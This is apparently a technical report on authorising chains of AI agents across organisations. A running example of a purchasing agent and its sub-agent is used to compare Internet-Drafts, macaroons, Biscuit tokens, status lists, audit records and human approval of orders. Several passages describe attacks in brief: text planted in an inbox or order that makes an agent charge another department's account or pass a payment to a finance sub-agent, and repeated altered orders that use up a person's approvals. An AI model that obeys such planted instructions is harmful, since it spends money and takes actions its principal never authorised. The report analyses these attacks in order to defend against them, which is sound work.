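It also matters who signs each new grant. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the holder of a grant signs the next one with the key its own grant is tied to. Asor's revision 01 states which key must verify the first grant, but not the later ones. If a supplier accepted any key for those later grants, a thief could copy the purchasing agent's grant, add a grant beneath it that names the thief's own key, and pass all the other checks. This looks like an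 oversight, and one more sentence in the draft would fix it.

The sender's signature must cover enough of the request to stop someone from using it elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues describe signed proofs that include the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier. They also note that one common element of a signed web request covers the path but not the host name, so the sender has to sign the host name separately. Otherwise a recipient might be able to forward the request to another service that uses the same path.

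Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that planted text cannot make the model reveal them.

### Keeping the order in Dana's name

Suppose the company that runs the sub-agent replaces Dana's name with Luis, a buyer in a department with a larger budget. The limits and keys might still be correct, but the manufacturer would charge the wrong department and its records would show that Luis ordered the parts. R5 requires the supplier to be able to detect this. The supplier reads the principal's name in the first grant, which it trusts because the manufacturer signed it, and checks that every later grant has the same principal.

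An implementer could easily leave this comparison out. Asor's eight verification steps don't include it, because the draft is meant to satisfy R1 alone. A supplier that followed only those steps could accept a chain in which the limits narrow properly but the principal changes from Dana to Luis.

Names can also differ for good reasons. Dana might be "d.meyer" at the manufacturer and "buyer 4471" at the supplier. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires the token to identify the user by the name that the receiving service uses. An authorisation server on that service's side translates the name, so the supplier would not have to trust anyone in between. If the company running the sub-agent translated it instead, the supplier could not tell whether that company had substituted a different user's name. A chain that crosses several companies should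 therefore keep the original name and leave the translation to the supplier.

### The confused deputy

The problem behind R6 is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the system directory where it was installed, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

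One user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler had that right for a different purpose and used it on the user's behalf.

An agent can be confused in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent works for two departments and can charge either department's account with the supplier. While it is working for Dana, planted text makes it charge the research lab's account. The agent is allowed to order parts and to use that account, so a supplier that checked only the agent's permission would accept the order.

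R6 adds a check on Dana. If E(p) is the set of actions that a principal p is entitled to take, the supplier allows an action a only if

a ∈ A(gₙ) and a ∈ E(p),

where ∈ means "belongs to". Dana has no right to use the lab's account, so the supplier refuses. This depends on R5, because a sub-agent that could change the principal to someone in the lab would pass the check.

Giving the agent all of Dana's rights and nothing more would also protect the lab's account, but anyone who took control of the agent could do everything Dana can. Reece calls this an over-privileged deputy. Requiring both permissions avoids the problem, because the agent's grant can be much smaller than Dana's rights.

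Hardy's compiler is also an example of where R6 needs care. The compiler had to write its statistics where users could not write, so a rule requiring both the compiler and the user to have permission would have blocked its ordinary bookkeeping. A service therefore has to separate what an agent does for its principal from what it does on its own behalf.

R6 will not stop every attack of this type either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a planted instruction to make a payment. The agent passes that instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the sub-agent pays. If the user is entitled to make payments, the check on the principal passes. R1 protects against this because a read-only limit in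 the first grant would carry through to the sub-agent's grant.

The supplier also needs to know what Dana is entitled to do, which it can look up for an account it manages itself. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, present a way to do this without rewriting a service's existing access rules. They add delegation and its limits as a further layer, and an agent's action must satisfy both the existing rules and the new layer. They prove that the layer preserves the existing rules, and they measure its computational overhead on large artificial rule sets.

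Dana's authority to spend the manufacturer's money is harder to check, because the manufacturer holds the records. If Dana changes jobs on the third day, the seven-day grant looks the same. Reece does not specify how the supplier would find out, and R3 rules out depending on a call to the manufacturer for each order. The supplier would need a recent statement of Dana's entitlements, or the manufacturer would have to withdraw the grant.

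### Tokens that can only get narrower

In the examples so far, each grant restates all its limits and the supplier compares them. Macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014, avoid this comparison. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the token's identifier. To narrow the token, a holder adds a restriction and computes a new code from it, using the old code as the key. The holder then passes on the restrictions and the new code, but not the old one.

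Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction in this way but cannot remove one, because removing it would require the earlier code, which cannot feasibly be worked out from the later one. The verifier repeats the calculation from the original secret and compares the results.

*CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons to delegate permissions within a group of agents. An orchestrating agent restricts its token to one set of data, called Projects, and passes it to a manager agent. The manager adds a read-only restriction and passes the token to a database agent, which can then read the Projects data and nothing else. Neither the orchestrator nor the manager has to contact the issuer to add its restriction.

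With macaroons, an agent can only narrow the set of allowed actions, so R1 holds automatically. If the purchasing agent adds "up to €6,000" to a token that already has "up to €5,000", both restrictions apply and the €6,000 has no effect. *AgentCap* (2026) uses grants that restate their limits, and treats any request to widen a limit as malformed. Both approaches are safe, but a tester who expects every product to reject a chain with a €6,000 step would wrongly fail a product that uses macaroons.

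Macaroons are a poor fit for Dana's case because the supplier would need the manufacturer's secret key to check them. With that key, the supplier could also make grants in the manufacturer's name. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes every verifier of a macaroon as a potential forger. Even if the supplier were honest, it could not use the macaroon to prove to a court that the manufacturer had authorised an order.

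Biscuit tokens solve this with public-key signatures. As *Vouchsafe* (2026) explains, a Biscuit contains a series of signed blocks of facts and rules, written in a small logic language, which the recipient can evaluate on its own. The supplier needs only public keys, which cannot be used to make grants.

Prakash's protocol, AIP, builds on Biscuit and adds a way to identify agents. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five delegations takes less than a millisecond, so neither size nor speed is a major obstacle. AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, but a system's designer may miss attacks that others would think of. According to Zhu and Wang, AIP applies its spending limit to each token separately and leaves the software that runs the agents to track total spending, so it would accept three €10,000 tokens without checking their combined value.

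### What OAuth Token Exchange records

With OAuth's Token Exchange extension, RFC 8693, an authorisation server makes each new token. The purchasing agent sends the server its existing token and requests a new one for the sub-agent. The new token can name Dana as the user, the sub-agent as the current actor and the purchasing agent as an earlier actor, so anyone who reads it can see who acted for whom.

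However, Asor points out that under the RFC, the recipient bases its decision only on the main contents of the token and the current actor. The token lists the earlier actors' names for the record, but not their limits. The supplier would see the sub-agent's €1,200 limit but not the purchasing agent's €5,000 limit, so it couldn't compare the two. The server may well have checked that the limit narrowed, but the supplier has to trust that it did. Reece also notes that a recipient has no guaranteed way to check that the principal stayed the same.

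This matters less if the supplier trusts the server. A server involved in every step can also track all three sub-agents and stop their combined total from exceeding €20,000. A supplier that checks separate signed chains has to keep that count itself. Asor regards the two designs as complementary because the token carries the evidence that a server would otherwise have first-hand.

### The proposals before the IETF

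Kasselman and colleagues' draft relies on servers. The WIMSE group has adopted it and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Revision 03, the last under the old name, treats an agent as a workload, which is a piece of running software with its own identifier and short-lived credentials. The access token identifies the user in one field and the agent in another, and the service must consider both. This gives the supplier the information it needs to start on R6.

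Kasselman and colleagues recommend another OAuth draft, on identity chaining, for requests that cross organisations. The agent exchanges its token for a signed statement addressed to the other organisation's authorisation server, which then issues a token for that organisation's services. Dana's supplier would therefore receive a token issued by its own server. The draft also suggests replacing this token inside the supplier's systems with one fixed to a single transaction, so that someone who stole the new token between the order desk and the billing system could not raise the amount.

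These measures limit the damage from stolen tokens, but they do not let the supplier compare the grants in Dana's chain. The draft defines no new protocol, so it has the same gap as Token Exchange.

Liu and colleagues also rely on a server, but theirs leaves more evidence. When one agent delegates to another, the server checks that the new policy is a subset of the old one and adds its signature to the delegating agent's. A companion draft, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), defines the record of these steps.

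The policies are small programs, and showing that one program never allows more than another is much harder than comparing two amounts. In Liu and colleagues' example, the token also contains only a web address for each policy. The supplier would have to download the policies to repeat the server's check, whereas R1 calls for verification from the grants the supplier has received. The draft recommends such addresses because a token containing everything might be too large for a web request.

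Four other drafts let agents narrow their own grants without contacting a server, and let the receiving service check the narrowed grant. They are the drafts by Asor and by Li and colleagues, Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026), and Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026).

| Draft | Who narrows the grant | Status |
|---|---|---|
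| Kasselman and colleagues | Authorisation server | Adopted by WIMSE in September 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | Authorisation server, with the agent's signature | Individual draft, revision 00, July 2026 |
| Niyikiza | Agent | Individual draft, revision 01, June 2026 |
| Li and colleagues | Agent | Individual draft, revision 03, July 2026 |
| Hassan | Agent | Individual draft, revision 00, August 2026; a revision 01 exists |
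| Asor | Agent | Individual draft, revision 01, September 2026 |

The draft backed by a working group does not provide the check that R1 calls for, and the drafts that come closest have no endorsement. Niyikiza's draft will lapse on 17 December 2026 unless the author renews it. The four agent-side drafts overlap a great deal, and Asor hopes to combine their draft with Niyikiza's. Until some of them merge, a supplier that wants to accept chains from many customers might have to support several formats that do almost the same thing.

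### Richer's objection

According to the IETF's draft minutes of the July 2026 meeting on agent protocols, Justin Richer questioned the usual view of attenuation, saying it is often "an expansion of rights within a limited scope". Richer was talking about the context that agents pass to each other across boundaries. The minutes contain only a one-sentence summary of the remark, so its exact meaning is uncertain, but it is still a good test of the subset definition.

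Before the purchasing agent delegated anything, the sub-agent could not order from the supplier. Afterwards it could place orders of up to €1,200, so its rights had expanded, as Richer says. But the subset rule compares the sub-agent's grant with the purchasing agent's, not with what the sub-agent could do before. The sub-agent's grant is narrower than the purchasing agent's, so the definition still holds.

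The objection does show how little the definition covers. Each delegation adds ways to misuse Dana's permission, because it adds another agent that can place orders, have its key stolen or read text planted by an attacker. A supplier that sees every grant pass the subset check might wrongly conclude that delegation can only make things safer.

Richer's phrase could also apply to a specialist that needs a right its delegator lacks. Suppose the sub-agent can do its job only by reading the supplier's stock levels, which neither Dana nor the purchasing agent may see. Under the subset rule, this right cannot come from Dana's chain. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant from an independent authority, which here would be the supplier. The sub-agent would then hold permissions from two sources, like Hardy's compiler, and the supplier would have to make sure that the sub-agent did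 not use the stock permission to give Dana information Dana may not see.

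## Checking and withdrawing permission across organisations

Every check on Dana's chain starts from the manufacturer's public key. If the supplier has the wrong key, or outdated information about which grants Dana has withdrawn, it can compare all the limits correctly and still accept an order it should refuse.

Four of Reece's requirements apply here: checking grants without an agreement about the interaction (R2) or a call to the manufacturer (R3), having recent, authentic information about withdrawals (R7), and keeping records that fit together and reveal tampering (R8).

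### Finding a key and knowing whose it is

R2 rules out only an agreement made for this interaction. Both companies can still rely on general infrastructure that each joined separately, such as domain names and web certificates. For 1,000 companies, an agreement between every pair would mean 499,500 agreements, while joining one shared system would take 1,000 registrations.

To check the manufacturer's signatures, the supplier needs a trust anchor, which is the key or certificate its checks start from. In revision 02, Reece distinguishes between obtaining this anchor and knowing that it belongs to the real manufacturer.

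The supplier's software can obtain the anchor automatically. If Dana's grant names the manufacturer's domain, the software can download a file of public keys from a standard location there, even if nobody at the manufacturer knows that the supplier exists. OAuth servers already publish files like this, and Kasselman and colleagues suggest that agents use them to find servers and their signing keys.

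Suppose an impostor registers a domain one letter away from the manufacturer's, publishes a key there and grants permissions in Dana's name. The supplier's software downloads the key, the signatures match and every limit narrows as it should. The supplier ships the parts to a stranger and bills the real manufacturer.

More signatures from the same domain wouldn't help, because the impostor can sign any claim about itself. A certificate authority or company register could vouch for the key, but then the supplier would depend on how carefully that body had checked, and would also need that body's genuine key. Somebody eventually has to connect a key to a company by other means, such as calling the phone number on an old invoice. Reece accepts that no mechanism removes this first-contact risk.

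The supplier can match its checks to what it stands to lose. Checking that the manufacturer controls a plausible domain may be enough for one €1,200 order paid in advance. Before giving the manufacturer €20,000 of credit, the supplier might look it up in the company register and phone its accounts department.

The supplier should not have to repeat this work whenever the manufacturer changes its key. Before retiring a key, the manufacturer can use it to sign a statement naming the next one. If each statement includes a hash of the previous statement, nobody can remove one unnoticed. A supplier that confirmed the first key can then follow the signatures to the current key, even if it missed several changes. Reece, who credits the idea to Iman Schrock of the EMILIA Protocol, says the work of first contact is done once and serves the whole relationship.

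This continuity does not protect a supplier that accepted an impostor's key at the start, because it will go on accepting the impostor's later keys. If the manufacturer loses its private key, it cannot sign a successor key, and the two companies have to start again. Someone who steals the private key can sign a successor key of their own, and Reece does not specify how the manufacturer would recover. The manufacturer could keep a second key offline to cancel the first, but the supplier would have to record that second key at first contact.

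### Asking the manufacturer or checking locally

With the right key, the supplier can verify what Dana granted, but not whether she has since withdrawn it. To find out, it can ask the manufacturer about each order, or keep a recent list of withdrawn grants and check that.

OAuth's method for checking a token is called introspection. The supplier sends the token to the server that issued it, and the server replies with whether the token is still active and what it allows.

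| | Ask about each order | Check a stored list |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A round trip to the manufacturer | Almost none |
| If the manufacturer's server fails | Orders stop at once | Orders continue until the list is too old |
| What the manufacturer learns | When and where its agents use their grants | That the supplier downloaded a list |
| When a withdrawal takes effect | At the next order | When the supplier gets a newer list, or the old one becomes too old |

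Web browsers faced the same choice over withdrawn website certificates, and every solution had a drawback. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) recounts that downloadable lists of withdrawn certificates did not scale well. Asking about one certificate at a time revealed which website a person was visiting. Some websites then attached a recent answer themselves, which was more private but gave browsers older information.

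Privacy can be another reason for the supplier to check a grant with its issuer. A grant that the supplier can check alone has to contain everything the supplier needs, including the user's identifier and the details of the transaction. If the token is only a reference number, the supplier learns nothing from it until the issuer answers, and the issuer can limit the answer to what the supplier needs. For this reason, Kasselman and colleagues prefer such tokens where a service should see as little as possible. In Dana's case, neither concern is serious, because the manufacturer will get an invoice for every order anyway. Both would matter much more if a patient's agent were contacting a clinic.

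R3 requires the supplier to be able to decide without a call, but does not forbid one. The supplier could use a stored list to check ordinary orders and ask the manufacturer about unusually large ones.

### How a status list works

The list that Looker and colleagues propose is close to becoming a standard. Revision 21 of their draft is due to join the Standards Track and is with the RFC Editor, who prepares approved documents for publication.

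An issuer gives each new token a numbered position on a status list. In the simplest version, each position is one bit, 0 for valid or 1 for invalid. A list can cover millions of tokens and still be small, because long runs of zeros compress well. The issuer signs and publishes the whole list. Since a supplier downloads the status of every token on the list at once, the publisher cannot tell which token the supplier is checking.

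That protection depends on the size of the list, so a manufacturer with five active grants would offer little protection. An issuer could also defeat it by making a separate list for each token, though a supplier that handled many tokens would notice how many lists it was downloading.

The supplier first checks the grant itself, because an expired grant fails whatever its status in the list. It then checks the list's signature and dates, and reads the bit at the grant's position. If any check fails, the supplier should refuse the order.

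The signature prevents an attacker from altering the list, but the attacker could still send yesterday's list, which is genuine but shows a grant withdrawn since then as valid. R7 therefore requires a limit on revocation staleness, the age of the supplier's information about withdrawals. When the list is older than the limit, the supplier must be able to refuse.

This limit is easy to set wrongly. Each list can include a "time to live", which is how long a supplier should keep a copy before looking for a new one. Looker and colleagues recommend counting this period from the download, to spread the load on servers. Suppose the manufacturer issues a list every 30 minutes, with a time to live of 30 minutes. A supplier that downloads the 10:00 list at 10:29 will use it until 10:59, when it is almost an hour old. To enforce a 30-minute limit, the supplier has to count from the time of issue. Looker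 and colleagues also offer this method for critical uses, but leave the choice to the relying party, which here is the supplier.

A supplier can meet both R2 and R3 on a first order from an unknown manufacturer, even with no stored list or key. R3 rules out depending on a call to the manufacturer, but the supplier can get the list and key elsewhere. A separate host can serve the list without being able to alter it, and the sub-agent can download a copy and attach it to the order. The key could come from a public directory.

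Status lists are harder to use for grants that agents make themselves. If the purchasing agent narrows its grant without contacting a server, the new grant has no position on the list. The manufacturer could reserve some positions for the purchasing agent. Otherwise, Dana could stop the sub-agent only by withdrawing the purchasing agent's grant, which would also stop all its other sub-agents. In either case, the supplier has to check the status of every grant in the chain, because withdrawing one should cancel all those below it.

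### What a late withdrawal costs

Suppose the manufacturer issues a list at 10:00 and the supplier downloads it immediately. At 10:01, Dana notices that the sub-agent is buying the wrong part and withdraws its grant. The supplier accepts lists up to 30 minutes old, and the 10:00 list shows the grant as valid.

The sub-agent places a €1,200 order every five minutes. The supplier accepts the six orders placed from 10:02 to 10:27, which total €7,200. It refuses the next order, at 10:32, because by then it has either a newer list that shows the withdrawal or no list recent enough to use.

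For steady orders, the most that can pass after a withdrawal is roughly

loss = orders per hour × value of each order × greatest age of the list in hours,

up to whatever remains of the grant's total. Here that is 12 × €1,200 × 0.5 = €7,200. The next table shows the effect of changing the age limit, assuming that the sub-agent had spent nothing before the withdrawal:

| Oldest list accepted | Orders that may pass | Value | New lists needed per day |
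|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | €1,200 | 288 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | €2,400 | 144 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | €7,200 | 48 |
| 60 minutes | 8 | €9,600 | 24 |

With a 60-minute limit, there would be time for 12 orders, but a ninth would take the sub-agent over its €10,000 total.

A shorter limit delays more good orders during an outage. Suppose the manufacturer's list server fails for 40 minutes, just after the supplier has downloaded a new list. With a 30-minute limit, the supplier has to refuse orders for the last ten minutes, which delays two good orders from an agent working at this rate. With a five-minute limit, it has to refuse them for 35 minutes, which delays seven good orders worth €8,400 in total. It also has to refuse orders from every other agent whose grants are on that list.

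The supplier can avoid much of this delay by downloading lists more often than its limit requires. If the manufacturer issues a list every five minutes and the supplier downloads each one, a withdrawal normally takes effect within about five minutes. The 30-minute limit then matters only during a failure, or when an attacker blocks the downloads.

Dana can also reduce the loss by changing the grant:

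| Change to the sub-agent's grant | Most it can spend after withdrawal, with a 30-minute list | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| €600 per order | €3,600 | It cannot buy anything dearer |
| €5,000 in total | €4,800 | It needs a new grant after four orders |
| Ten-minute lifetime | €2,400 | The purchasing agent makes six grants an hour |

The ten-minute grant works even without a status list. Kasselman and colleagues favour short-lived credentials partly because such credentials can replace explicit revocation, but Looker and colleagues warn that reissuing tokens adds to the issuer's burden.

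All these figures assume that the sub-agent keeps to 12 orders an hour, but its grant doesn't enforce that rate. If planted text took control of it at 10:01, it could place eight orders within seconds. The supplier would then lose as much with a five-minute list as with a 60-minute one. A limit on orders per hour, which neither Dana's grant nor the sub-agent's includes, would protect the supplier better here than a newer list.

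The manufacturer could also message the supplier as soon as Dana withdraws a grant. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework for such alerts, and require recipients to act on them without undue delay. This could reduce the loss to a single order or none. But the supplier has to subscribe first, and if no message arrives, it cannot tell whether Dana has withdrawn no grants or a message was lost, so it still needs a limit on how old its information can be.

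### What existing approaches provide

Companies already have several ways to give agents access to other organisations' services, but most were designed for companies that know each other. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes one that is important for business software. The grant is known as ID-JAG, and the pattern of using it is known as Cross App Access. The document is an OAuth working-group draft, and revision 04, from May 2026, was due to expire on 22 November.

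Their main example is a company whose staff use a wiki and a chat application from different vendors. Staff sign in to both through the company's identity provider, the system that manages their accounts. When the wiki needs an employee's chat messages, the identity provider issues a grant, which the chat application's server exchanges for an access token if its rules allow. The employee doesn't have to approve another connection. This is a form of the identity chaining that Kasselman and colleagues recommend.

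Dana's supplier could use this design if it already let the manufacturer's staff sign in through the manufacturer's identity provider. Parecki and colleagues limit it to such cases, and the supplier must configure each identity provider it trusts, so the design does not meet R2. It does meet R3, because the supplier's own server issues the token and nobody has to contact the manufacturer when an order arrives.

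An agent may be able to keep acting after its permission is withdrawn, until its access token expires. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours. If the manufacturer blocked Dana's agent just after the supplier's server had issued a token, the agent could keep ordering for a day, unless the manufacturer had another way to alert the supplier. These lifetimes are only examples, and a supplier could choose a much shorter one for its tokens.

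The supplier also does not see a chain of grants under this design. Each further step between organisations needs a new grant from an identity provider that the next service trusts. Parecki and colleagues leave it to later extensions to define how a grant should identify an agent acting for the user.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has an extension called enterprise-managed authorisation that is built on the same grant. An administrator decides in the company's identity provider which staff may use which tools, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*. This is meant to replace many separate approvals that nobody oversees. The employer wants central oversight in this case, whereas R3 is partly meant to stop the originating organisation from seeing every use of a grant.

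The extension is stable, and Anthropic's Claude supports it. Support in Keycloak, an open-source identity system, was still experimental in September 2026. Keycloak could accept these grants but not yet issue them, and its developers advised against using the feature in production. The extension relies on ID-JAG, so it has the same strengths and gaps.

MCP's main specification reaches many more developers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026. But authorisation remains optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines it only for connections over HTTP, the web's transfer protocol.

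The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six authorisation changes and notes that none is a fundamentally new concept. Three help software deal with the right authorisation server. They clarify the rules for finding the server, require the software to check the issuer's name when a response includes one, and forbid it from using one server's credentials at another. The other three cover how software describes itself when it registers, asks for further permissions, and requests tokens that renew its access during long tasks.

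According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the new version also discourages automatic registration and favours details that the software's owner publishes on its own domain. This helps with the part of R2 that software can automate. But the software could follow every rule and still connect to an impostor's server. None of the six changes addresses withdrawn grants or shared records.

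WIMSE and SPIFFE identities show which piece of software is calling. SPIFFE is a widely used system in which each program's identifier combines a trust domain, such as a company, with the program's place in it. The system checks facts about the program and where it is running before issuing a credential, then automatically replaces the credential periodically.

Otsuka and colleagues rate this the most mature way to authenticate agents, but point out that it provides no authorisation. Dana's supplier could check the sub-agent's identity locally, but would first have to find and confirm the keys of the company that runs the sub-agent, as it did with the manufacturer's keys. If Dana withdrew the grant, the sub-agent's identity would remain valid, because the sub-agent would still be the same program.

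| Approach | Shared identity provider? | R2 | R3 | R7 | R8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-JAG and Cross App Access | Yes | No | Yes | Expiry only | No |
| Enterprise-managed authorisation in MCP | Yes | No | Yes | Expiry only | No |
| MCP's July 2026 changes | No | Help in finding servers | Depends on the token | No | No |
| WIMSE or SPIFFE identities | No | Not by themselves | Yes, for identity | Expiry of the identity only | Names for the records |

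Cross App Access may be enough for a supplier with a few large customers. A supplier that wants to take orders from any manufacturer would have to combine signed chains of grants with status lists, and decide for itself how to handle first contact with a new one.

### Joining the records of three organisations

Months later, the manufacturer disputes the 10:27 order. No single company saw everything that happened. The manufacturer knows what Dana allowed, the company that runs the sub-agent knows what the sub-agent sent, and the supplier knows what it received.

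Investigators can join these records if they share identifiers that nobody can change unnoticed. A hash of each grant works well, because anyone with the grant can compute the same value:

| Organisation | What it records | What links it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Both grants and the withdrawal at 10:01 | Hashes of both grants |
| Company running the sub-agent | The grant it received and the orders it sent | Hash of the sub-agent's grant, order number |
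| Supplier | The order, the grants, the status list and its decision | Hashes of both grants, order number |

An investigator starts with the supplier's record of the order and uses the order number to find it in the sub-agent's log. The investigator then uses the hash of the sub-agent's grant to trace the order to the manufacturer's records, and from there to Dana. The hashes are more reliable than the times, because the three companies' clocks may differ by a few minutes.

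Under R8, any change to an organisation's records should also be detectable. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the 10:27 entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. However, the company that keeps the log could recalculate every later hash and produce a consistent false version. To guard against this, the company can regularly give its latest hash to the other companies or to an independent party, so that a rewritten log would not match the hashes they hold.

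A hash cannot show that a company left something out from the start, but the other records can help. If the sub-agent's log has no 10:27 order but the supplier holds one signed with the sub-agent's key, the log is incomplete or someone else used the key. If two of the companies agreed to hide an order, the third might have no way to find out.

### Why a record of the order does not prove permission

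Suppose the supplier's log records only that the sub-agent ordered parts for €1,200 on Dana's behalf at 10:27 and that the supplier accepted. Even if the entry is accurate and hashes show that nobody has altered it, it doesn't establish that Dana's grant allowed the order. The sub-agent could have exceeded its total limit, or the supplier's software could have skipped a check.

Kasselman and colleagues require a fuller record that includes the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, a number that links related events, and any withdrawals of permission with their causes. The record would show an investigator what the supplier decided, but not whether the decision was right.

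To find that out, the investigator has to repeat the decision with the same information. They need the grants, the signed order, the public keys the supplier trusted, the status list it used, the running total and whatever it knew about Dana's own entitlements. For the 10:27 order, this evidence would show that Dana had withdrawn the grant 26 minutes earlier, but the supplier's list was 27 minutes old and within its age limit. The supplier therefore followed its rules when it accepted an order Dana no longer wanted. The companies' terms of business determine who pays for the order, which Reece's requirements do not settle.

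Privacy and security advice can make this evidence harder to keep. Looker and colleagues recommend that relying parties delete old status lists they no longer need. They also advise issuers not to offer past lists on request unless they have a strong reason, because this could let others track a token's history. A supplier that expects disputes should therefore keep its own copy of each list it relied on.

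Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's identifier or hash, because a thief could copy a whole token from the log. But if all three companies kept only hashes, nobody could later read the limits in the grants. Keeping the full grants is safer if using them requires proof of possession.

Someone who steals the manufacturer's key next year could sign a grant and date it to this year. If the supplier gave a log hash to an independent party when the genuine grant was made, the hash would show that this grant already existed. The forged grant would have no such evidence. Reece also warns that quantum computers may break today's signatures, which matters if the companies must keep records for many years.

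## Requiring a person to approve a particular action

Dana's grant lets the purchasing agent spend up to €5,000 on an order without asking. Suppose Dana wants to approve any order above €3,000 before it goes through. Under R10, a grant can mark a class of actions as needing a person's approval when the agent carries them out, and the supplier must refuse a marked action that arrives without that approval. Reece also lists exporting or deleting a data set, changing a safety limit and triggering something physical among the actions that might need approval.

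### The mark and the approval

The mark has to be part of the grant, and later grants may add to it but never remove it. When the purchasing agent delegates to a sub-agent, it could require approval for orders above €1,000, but it could not raise Dana's threshold to €4,000 or leave it out.

As before, A(g) is the set of actions that a grant g allows. Write M(g) for the actions that need approval under g. R10 then requires that

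M(gᵢ) ⊇ M(gᵢ₋₁) ∩ A(gᵢ) for every i from 2 to n,

where ∩ means "the actions in both sets". If one grant marks an action and the next grant still allows it, the next grant must mark it too.

A supplier whose software does not recognise the mark must refuse the action. If suppliers could ignore unfamiliar marks, an agent could avoid Dana's approval by ordering from a supplier whose software was too old to recognise the mark.

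The approval must come from an accountable person who is distinct from the agent, so Dana can approve her own agent's orders. It covers one exact action, including its details, the resource it affects and the principal. The supplier must be able to check the approval when the order arrives, without calling the manufacturer or a separate approval service.

To verify an approval, the supplier needs a valid signature, a key it trusts, evidence that the key belongs to someone entitled to approve, and recent information about withdrawals. The manufacturer could sign a statement that Dana's key may approve orders, and the agent could attach it to the order. Reece calls for tighter limits on the age of this information for actions with greater consequences, and for refusal if any of it is missing.

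An approval does not widen the grant. If Dana approved an order for €6,000, the supplier would still refuse it, because the grant is limited to €5,000. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a payment design from the vendor ChainIT, likewise states that approval cannot make up for a lack of authority.

### Dana's €4,800 order

The purchasing agent proposes an order for 40 pumps at €120 each, for delivery to the main plant. Dana reads it on her phone and approves it, and the phone signs a hash of the order with her key. When an order arrives with this approval, the supplier computes the hash of that order and compares it with the hash signed with Dana's key.

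The comparison works only if both sides write the order in the same way, because "€4,800" and "4800.00 EUR" have different hashes. R10 therefore calls for a declared rule for converting between the two forms. If the rule is missing or ambiguous, the supplier must treat the approval as failed rather than guess. Schrock (2026), in an individual Internet-Draft on identifying actions, adds that the service must work out the identifier from the operation it is about to perform. If it accepted an identifier sent with the request, the agent could attach the approved order's hash to a different order.

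Suppose a bug first makes the agent send the order with the wrong delivery address. It then corrects the address, and later sends the correct order again:

| Order submitted | Is the approval valid? | Does the order match it? | Supplier's decision | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pumps, €4,800, to a warehouse | Yes | No | Refuse | Unused |
| 40 pumps, €4,800, to the main plant | Yes | Yes | Accept | Used |
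| The same order again | Yes | Yes | Refuse, already used | Used |

The approval in the last row is still genuine and matches the order. The supplier refuses only because its own records show that it has already acted on that approval. Reece therefore recommends recording whether the approval was good separately from whether the supplier went ahead. If the log allowed only "valid" or "invalid", an investigator might later look for a forged signature when there was none.

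### Why a refusal must not use up the approval

A careless design would mark the approval as used as soon as the supplier read it. The supplier would then notice the wrong address and refuse the order, and Dana would have to approve the same order again.

An attacker who can submit orders with Dana's approval could do this on purpose by sending a slightly wrong order, waiting for Dana to approve again, and repeating. Reece describes this as a denial of service aimed at the person. It is hard to spot because the supplier's log shows only correct refusals. It does the most damage when people approve actions in advance for equipment that will work offline, since nobody may be reachable to approve again. Reece cites Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT-CAID*, as a published example of the defect and its correction.

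Under R10, the supplier uses up an approval only by accepting the order. It may reserve the approval while it checks its stock or the manufacturer's credit, but must release the approval if it refuses the order. Reece specifies this outcome and leaves the sequence of checks to the implementer.

Someone can therefore submit any number of altered orders against one approval. None will succeed if an order must match the approval exactly, but they still use the supplier's computing time and storage. *Evidence Challenge* (2026), another individual draft, notes that enforcing single use requires a service to keep records even when it refuses a request. The draft limits those records and requires the service to refuse requests when it cannot store another record.

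### Several servers and lost replies

Large suppliers run several copies of their ordering system. Suppose Dana's agent sends the approved order to one server, gets no quick reply, and sends it to another. If each server keeps its own list of used approvals, both accept the order, and the manufacturer gets 80 pumps for €9,600. No signature can prevent this, because both servers receive the same valid approval.

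The servers need a shared record, like the shared counter for Dana's total, that lets only one of them claim an approval, in a single step. Reece explicitly requires a server that cannot reach the record to refuse rather than risk a second use, so a network fault at the supplier may delay a valid order.

A shared record works within one company, but *Evidence Challenge* does not claim to stop two independently run gateways from each accepting the same action. Dana's approval should therefore name the supplier, so that no other company can accept it.

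The harder case is a failure after the supplier has accepted the order. Its ordering system passes the order to the warehouse, but the connection drops before the warehouse replies, so the supplier does not know whether the pumps have been sent. Reece does not allow the supplier to treat the approval as permission to try again without first finding out what happened to the original attempt. Blackburn and colleagues have the same rule for payments. After a timeout, the system must treat the outcome as unknown and look up the original transaction by its reference before submitting anything new.

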